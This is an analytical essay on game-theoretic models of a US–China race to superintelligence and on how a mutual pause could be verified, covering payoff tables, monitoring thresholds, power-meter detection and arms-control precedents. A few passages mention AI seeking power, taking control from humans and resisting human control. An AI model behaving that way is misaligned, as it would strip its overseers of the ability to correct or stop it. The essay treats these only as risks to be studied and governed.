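| Argument added at each step | C | T | R | S | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no confidence is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no confidence is enough |
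| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the thresholds are only illustrative. They argue for lowering T because AI may improve in many small steps, none of which lets a country dominate a rival one step behind. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate, and its rival could prevent that lead by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres.

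Without the last revision, racing is never worse than restraint and sometimes better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise C from 3 to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer, but that assumes the two governments can cooperate effectively, which is part of what they need to show. On the other hand, they overstate T, the payoff for racing alone, because they subtract the danger of haste only when both sides race, although one reckless project could also end in disaster. If T fell by 1 for that reason, the third row would already be a stag hunt, with a threshold of 50%.

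The two papers also disagree about how powerful superintelligence would be. Katzke and Futerman's case that a race is so dangerous depends on it being overwhelmingly powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would be, at least for a country only slightly ahead. More powerful AI increases both the prize and the harm, so we cannot tell from its power alone which game the two governments are in.

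A threat of sabotage could reduce T further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that each great power be ready to disable any rival project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this but doubt it would last. Better-defended data centres might leave missiles as the only effective threat, and more efficient software could eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

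### A leader and a laggard

The models above treat the two countries as equals, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one is ahead. Each government either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone if a racing country wins, and no chance if a pausing country wins. A safe win is worth 1 and, when the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. The harm from a catastrophe is measured on the same scale, so a harm of 2 is twice the value of a safe win.

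The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes all and cutting corners on safety helps a lot. Each cell gives the range of harm that produces the outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same pace | Both race | Stag hunt | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
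| 88% | below 1.4 | – | 1.4–3.6 | above 3.6 |

These four worlds are called Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Subversion arises because cutting corners helps the laggard much more than the leader. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning at equal pace, racing against a pausing rival raises it to only 97%, which is not worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard can raise its own chance from 12% to 38%.

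The size of one country's lead can change the game even if neither side's fears change. When the harm is 2, two equal countries are in a stag hunt and could agree to pause. If one has a small lead, both race, because the laggard has more to gain from racing and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore it. If the lead is large, the leader pauses and the laggard races. So if the United States is well ahead, its restraint might encourage China to speed up.

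A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If losing the race without harm is worth 0.3 instead of 0, equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once the harm is above 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has about the same effect, because cutting corners helps less when the result depends more on luck. Roussel and colleagues describe this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their model.

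In this model, a country that "pauses" can still win the race, so pausing means developing AI slowly and carefully. A moratorium that stopped work altogether would delay the benefits of superintelligence for both sides, so justifying it would take a greater fear of catastrophe than justifying slow development.

The 15% risk is another weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model requires the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which those researchers were not estimating. If racing carried a 5% risk, equal countries could agree to pause only if the harm was above 2.9. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, although anyone can rerun their formulas with less alarming numbers.

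### Does it help to know how close the rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of this race. Each team has some level of skill and decides how much of it to devote to safety. The team with the most left over wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the amount the winner devoted to safety. Suppose two teams care only about winning, and both know that one is ahead by 0.2 in skill. The leader devotes exactly 0.2 to safety, because if it devoted more, the other team could overtake it by devoting less. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With a lead of 0.6, it would be 40%. The paper also finds that the danger tends to increase the more the teams know about their own and each other's abilities.

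Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more hopeful conclusion with a related model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They found that knowing the gap in capability makes close rivals compete harder but lets distant rivals relax, and that the second effect usually outweighs the first. Neither result is very reassuring for the United States and China. Recent tests put leading Chinese open-weight models about four to eight months behind American closed ones, which looks more like the dangerous case of close rivals.

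In both of these models, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals who can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced rival gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both sides' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the two race. When it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, and one side cannot bring about the better outcome by slowing down alone.

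Faster safety research makes restraint easier. In one example, where the risk above the safety line is constant, restraint is possible if that risk is at least 0.5 and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. If safety research advances at three quarters of that speed, the minimum risk falls to 0.25.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes restraint harder to sustain unless the risk of disaster is high. AI companies often have internal models that are more advanced than anything they have released, and the longer they keep a model hidden, the bigger the lead they can build before a rival responds. Information therefore seems most useful when the rivals can still act on it. If they have already committed themselves, they may only learn from it how close the race is.

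Fudenberg and Koh model companies, though they think their results might apply to the United States and China. In their cooperative equilibrium, the leader sometimes has to stop and let the other side catch up, which would be hard for Washington to accept.

### When racing is the rational choice

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on who gets it first. A government that believes this has a serious reason to race.

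In RAND's terms, suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing and x is still 0.3, so r is 20. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, twice the prize, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma only if cutting corners adds at least 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the two countries were so evenly matched that cutting corners made victory certain, x would be 0, r would be 50, and the threshold would be 25 points.

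H includes only the extra harm that haste causes. A government will put it near zero if it thinks AGI will be safe, or if it expects disaster at any speed. Advocates of racing also argue that researchers need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them, so slower development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. They add that some dangers, such as a preventive war, call for laws and diplomacy, which cannot be hurried in the same way. Their point about diplomacy is stronger, because AI might also speed up safety research.

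The size of the prize is the easiest part of Aschenbrenner's case to question. If the loser could still get 80 by adopting the technology a little later, r would fall from 20 to 4, and an extra risk of 2 points would turn the race into a stag hunt. Earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity took a long time to change the military balance, and theft or spying could shorten a leader's advantage. But if AI began improving itself very quickly without human help, which nobody has seen yet, a lead of a few months might be decisive. A government that puts even a modest probability on that outcome could reasonably decide that it faces a prisoner's dilemma.

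### What do Washington and Beijing believe?

In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed their approaches to AI safety and risk. In its account of the meeting, the United States also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while China protested about American restrictions on its technology industry. They issued no joint statement. Both sides were willing to discuss the danger, but the talks gave neither much evidence of how large the other thought it was.

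Since then, Washington's public statements have put more weight on the benefits of winning. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan that July said it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also called for testing advanced models for national security risks, so the administration did not dismiss the danger altogether.

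Chinese official texts say more about losing control of AI. A national standards committee's safety framework of September 2024 listed the possibility of AI one day seeking power and trying to take control from humans. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. China may also expect to gain less from being first. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models and China on spreading AI through its economy. If a country can gain most of the benefit of AGI by adopting it soon after its rival, B is close to A and r is small.

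But official texts are weak evidence, because a country that is behind has good reason to stress the dangers of speed. China's companies have kept building more capable models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, partly because many advanced models were still open to everyone. Since then, Alibaba has kept the weights of its latest flagship private and Beijing has proposed export controls on the largest models, which weakens that part of their argument.

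The alarm over Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 changed attitudes in Washington and Beijing, but it is hard to say whether it made restraint more attractive to them. The model's hacking abilities are mainly a danger in the wrong hands, so a government could want more safeguards without worrying more about losing control of AI. It could also conclude that the country with the best model would have a powerful weapon. Mythos therefore probably raised both governments' estimates of the harm AI could do and of the benefit of winning the race. They returned to talks on AI, but the race continued.

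The calls for human control and "joint guardrails" from the Shenzhen summit that November are compatible with a belief in catastrophic risk, but neither leader is known to have said there that development should slow down. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips. A government that thinks it is in a race can be expected to try to hold back a competitor, although Washington may also have wanted to keep the chips from China's military.

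Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, making a moratorium more plausible. Much of their evidence about governments comes from the Biden years, including an executive order on AI safety that Trump later revoked. Their polls are of Americans, and they offer little evidence about what Chinese leaders think. Stronger recent evidence comes from industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies' profits.

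### When only one side is afraid

RAND's basic model assumes that both governments judge the harm alike. Suppose instead that, in the first example, China puts the harm at 3 and the United States puts it at 1. China is in a stag hunt and would restrain itself if the United States did. But the United States does better by accelerating, whatever China does. China can work this out, and expects a payoff of 3 if it accelerates too and 1.4 if it doesn't. Both therefore race, although China values mutual restraint at 6. The result is the same if the United States is the fearful side, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race.

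In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frightened government may stop racing even if its rival doesn't. If the two countries are equal, it would have to put the harm above 8.9, since below that it would rather race than let a reckless rival win. A laggard with a 12% chance of winning would have to put the harm above about 16. A frightened leader is therefore more likely than a frightened laggard to stop alone, and the laggard's fear will usually change little unless the leader shares it.

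Even two governments that fear the harm may race if each doubts that the other fears it. Suppose that both put the harm at 2, so each will hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that the other will. If Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is a sceptic who will accelerate, it can be at most 70% confident that Beijing will hold back, so it accelerates.

A frightened government could try to persuade a sceptical one, but the sceptic would find its warnings as hard to trust as its promises. Evidence that the sceptic can check for itself should work better. If the two governments agreed on a test for signs that a model resists human control, each could run it on its own country's models and would not have to rely on the other's results. A serious accident that both could study might be even more convincing.

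The frightened side could also offer the other a concession in return for restraint. In the example above, the United States gains only 0.6 by accelerating alone, while China thinks mutual restraint is worth 3 more than a race. If China offered a trade concession worth 0.7 for as long as the United States kept to the slower pace, the United States would no longer gain by accelerating alone. But it would still be in a stag hunt, and would have to be at least 90% confident that China was also keeping to the slower pace for restraint to be its better choice.

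## How much verification would a mutual pause need, and how long could it last?

A government that must be 80% or 90% confident of its rival's restraint will want to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without verification. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress.

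The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its own programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that eventually employed more than 30,000 people. Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, which *Nuclear blindness*, an article on the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, calls modest beside the cost of nuclear weapons research. It was also easy to hide, because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax.

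Outsiders got a clue in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it. The West learned how large the Soviet bioweapons programme was only after the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, 15 years after Biopreparat was created. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

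The prospect of earlier discovery might not have deterred the Soviet government. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the convention and saw little military need for them, so it was unlikely to retaliate by making more. The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, the Soviet official who described the secret smallpox work, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former sites in 1991.

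### How much detection deters a breakout?

A pause in frontier AI would need a way to detect violations and a response that violators fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies both requirements using illustrative inputs. It models a 36-month pause in which a leader and a follower stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. A breakout is a secret return to development.

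Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
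| It advances alone (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A mutual pause is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither side would pause without monitoring. If a country discovers a violation within its response window, it restarts its own programme and both sides get a payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would leave that country with only 0.6. If it discovers the violation too late, the violator gets 3.2.

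Let m be the monitoring intensity, the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout, and let w be the response window in months. The monitoring intensity needed to deter a breakout follows in four steps.

1. The chance that monitoring misses a breakout for the whole window is e^(−mw).
2. A breakout is therefore worth (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T on average.
3. Complying is at least as good if C is no lower than that, which means e^(−mw) ≤ (C−R)/(T−R).
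4. Taking logarithms gives **m ≥ ln((T−R)/(C−R)) / w**.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The response window starts at 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032, or about a 3% chance of discovery each month. The chance of discovery over the whole window is then about 32%.

A 32% chance of timely detection is enough because a violator has more to lose than to gain. It gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time, so at 32% the expected gain and loss cancel out. The compliance condition for repeated dealings also weighs gain against loss, but here the violator's loss comes within a single round.

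A government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Monitoring at this level deters only a government that calculates as Gan assumes. A leader who overestimated the gains from breaking out, or thought the inspectors incompetent, might still try. Monitoring would have to be six times as intense to cut the success rate to 10%.

Neither side would agree to that. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 × m, and a country gains only C−R = 1.5 from the pause, so it would accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that limit, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

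### Why the pause has a time limit

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer, so its progress slows.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower breaks out after a year, it has the same distance to cover as on the first day but four times the computing power. The leader therefore has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

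| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both sides would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The two limits meet at month 18.9, when the window falls to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough, and the pause could last through month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a violator could catch up, so Gan's model would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, longer than the window on the first day, so the pause could never start.

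Slow decisions also shorten how long the pause can last. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the pause would be supportable only to month 10.9. A detection standard that is adequate at first can also become too slow later. Finding a breakout within ten months is soon enough at the start, but after a year the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

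Gan's results raise doubts about Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's basic example could support.

### How far can we trust these dates?

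The idea that growing computing power shortens the response window is more reliable than any particular date. The next table shows how the limit changes when Gan varies one input at a time.

| Change to the basic example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
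| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader can also break out faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower gets 41% of its early progress from the leader's ideas | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal computing power and gets nothing from the leader | never |

The length of the pause depends heavily on how much the follower relies on the leader. In the basic example, the follower's own research achieves what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. China probably has more than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures showing that known Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5%. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. A more self-reliant China would catch up faster, which would shorten the pause.

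Gan also assumes that passing the frozen leader is decisive in itself. But in his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day and meets no response for all 36 months still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by breaking out. The limit would then depend on the leader's temptation to break the pause, which Gan studies less closely.

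The pause would fail at once if the prize, T, were 4 instead of 3.2. Deterrence would then require a 50% chance of discovery within the first window. Each country would have to accept monitoring of 0.058, but the most it is willing to accept is 0.056.

A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain either. The payoffs above use milder risks than the scenario behind Gan's model, in which full-speed development by the leader alone has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a race between the two countries an 80% chance. At those odds, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than start a race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, so the threat to restart becomes believable at month 6.1, and the pause can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. If the 75% risk is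 cut to 25%, each side gains so little from cooperating that the pause lasts only a few days.

Some of Gan's simplifications make cooperation look harder than it may be. He considers one round of decisions at a time, but governments that expected to renew a pause would have more to lose by cheating. He also takes the growth of computing power as given. If an agreement capped new chips as well, the window would shrink more slowly, though better algorithms could still let a violator do more with the chips it had. On the other hand, he assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, which may make cooperation look easier than it is.

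The US and China could divide a long pause into shorter terms and require faster detection at each renewal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. But companies that expect the limit to lapse can prepare to speed up as soon as it does. Finke would let a country leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the remaining members could respond if an outsider began to build one.

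### What could inspectors watch?

AI development leaves more physical traces than a secret vaccine plant because it needs large numbers of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden existing chips, and checking what the declared chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to track because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain, but their analysis leaves out political objections.

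Hidden data centres are much harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study in which software that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts is roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. Large sites have distinctive cooling towers, while a cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to hide them. About a million chips worldwide may have no traceable owner.

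How useful a hidden site would be to a government depends on how much computation the agreement allows in a training run. Four proposed agreements would set caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the lowest cap in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 could reach the highest in about nine and a half months. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it permits more dangerous models.

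Inspectors can learn a lot about a declared site from its electricity use, because large training runs repeat the same steps, which makes power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The only one of eight disguises that worked was to vary the work in each step by extreme amounts. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

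If real data centres behave like the simulated ones, this is far better than the 32% over a year that Gan's example requires. The test wouldn't help at a site with no meter, so a violator would do better to train somewhere the inspectors don't know about. The daily test also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors who checked 100 clusters every day would get about 37 false alarms a year. Inspectors should therefore investigate an alarm before either country ends its pause in response.

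*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, reviews six largely independent kinds of verification. They think states could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work with little preparation, but a determined state could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

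| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chip factories and registering chips | Where new chips go | Feasible while few companies make them |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Good above about 10 megawatts without concealment, poor below |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable soon, but nobody knows how effective |
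| Power meters | Whether a declared site is training a model | Promising in simulations |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether a site ran only the work it declared | Designs exist, but need building and testing |
| Security features in chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Basic versions exist, but not secure enough against a state |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often replace verification methods that don't exist yet. Remote control is further off, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of a system that would require several governments to approve a training run before it could start.

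### When inspection helps an attacker

Governments may refuse this kind of access even if they intend to comply. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring must reveal enough about a state to prove its compliance "but not so much as to threaten its security". Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and rivals then prefer an arms race.

In Iraq, one of their cases, UN inspectors searched for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the buildings used by the services that protected Saddam Hussein. The next month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam therefore had good reason to fear that inspections would help his enemies attack him, whatever he was hiding.

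Inspectors at an AI data centre could learn where to aim a missile or how to cut off the power. They might also steal a model or find out what the armed forces use it for. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this danger. After subtracting those resources, he finds that the pause is initially worth 0.64 more to each side than a race. This surplus falls to 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months. A country would refuse inspections if it judged the danger to be greater than the surplus.

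Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that the problem is worst for technologies with both civilian and military uses. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if one facility serves both, they see more than they should. AI has both features, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that arms control for AI in general would succeed. But they think a limit on superintelligence could work even if the balance between transparency and security is poor. That seems right only if both governments gain a great deal from the limit, because the gains would have to outweigh the risks of inspection.

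Technical proposals try to give inspectors an answer without revealing the data behind it. The two sides could build a small computer centre that both guard, use it to check a sample of a company's records, and release only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checks, but so far it is only a schematic design. A power meter would reveal even less, but neither device would hide the data centre's location.

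Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. *Part III* of a series on secure AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each monitored chip carry two security processors, one made by each side, and lock itself if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take random samples from the production line. If they tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip when there were 1,000, and would almost certainly find one when there were 10,000.

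The United States and the Soviet Union had to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without exposing secret missile designs. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors stationed outside the gates X-rayed the closed canisters that came out. The images showed which type of missile was inside, but not its full design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the nuclear record that the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements are manageable, provided that governments develop secure methods that protect secrets and set up a partial inspection system before a crisis makes them want a treaty.

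### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a threat of sabotage that would need no inspectors. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might start with spying and covert interference with training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and bomb them as a last resort.

A believable threat of sabotage would reduce the need for monitoring. Suppose that in Gan's example, a violator caught in time had its data centres wrecked by its rival, leaving it with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0. The chance of discovery needed to deter a breakout at the start would fall from 32% to 22%, and the pause could be sustained until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

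But the threat still depends on discovering the project in time, and the response may be too weak to stop it or too dangerous to carry out. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge. A state that misjudged its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

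Iran's nuclear programme shows the limits of covert sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Bombing can also lead a country to hide its programme. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war.

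An attack on data centres in the United States or China could also start a war between nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race.

The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A country that declares its data centres gives a potential saboteur a list of targets, so a rival's threats make it less willing to declare them. It is also unlikely to welcome inspectors from a country that is openly preparing to attack those sites. The threat is more useful as a reason to accept a pause than as a substitute for one, because each government expects to gain less from a breakout if it believes the other could disrupt a secret project.

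### Who would have to prove what?

The 2026 calls to slow AI development mostly leave verification for later. A letter with more than 1,300 signatures did not specify how a slowdown would work, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist supported coordinating to slow future development. Neither company committed to a formal pause in the meantime.

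Each government publicly puts the burden of proof on the other. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a post about the coming talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV said the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies, and called for outside audits of firms such as Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two sides can hold talks on pacing without trusting each other, as long as both understand the danger. That shared understanding may be enough to start talks, but in Gan's example each side would break a mutual pause without monitoring, even though both prefer it to a race. The think tank's five proposals for the September talks included an emergency line, a shared definition of a serious threat and a working group on pacing. None of the five would have let either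 side inspect the other's data centres.

The American companies could meet part of CCTV's demand without waiting for Beijing. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI models from January 2028. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor that an American company had chosen and paid, and an audit of known models would not detect an undeclared project. A trial of power meters at one data centre in each country would be a better test of whether the two governments could verify a pause. The trial would reveal little about either side's models, and engineers could find out whether the method works outside a simulation.
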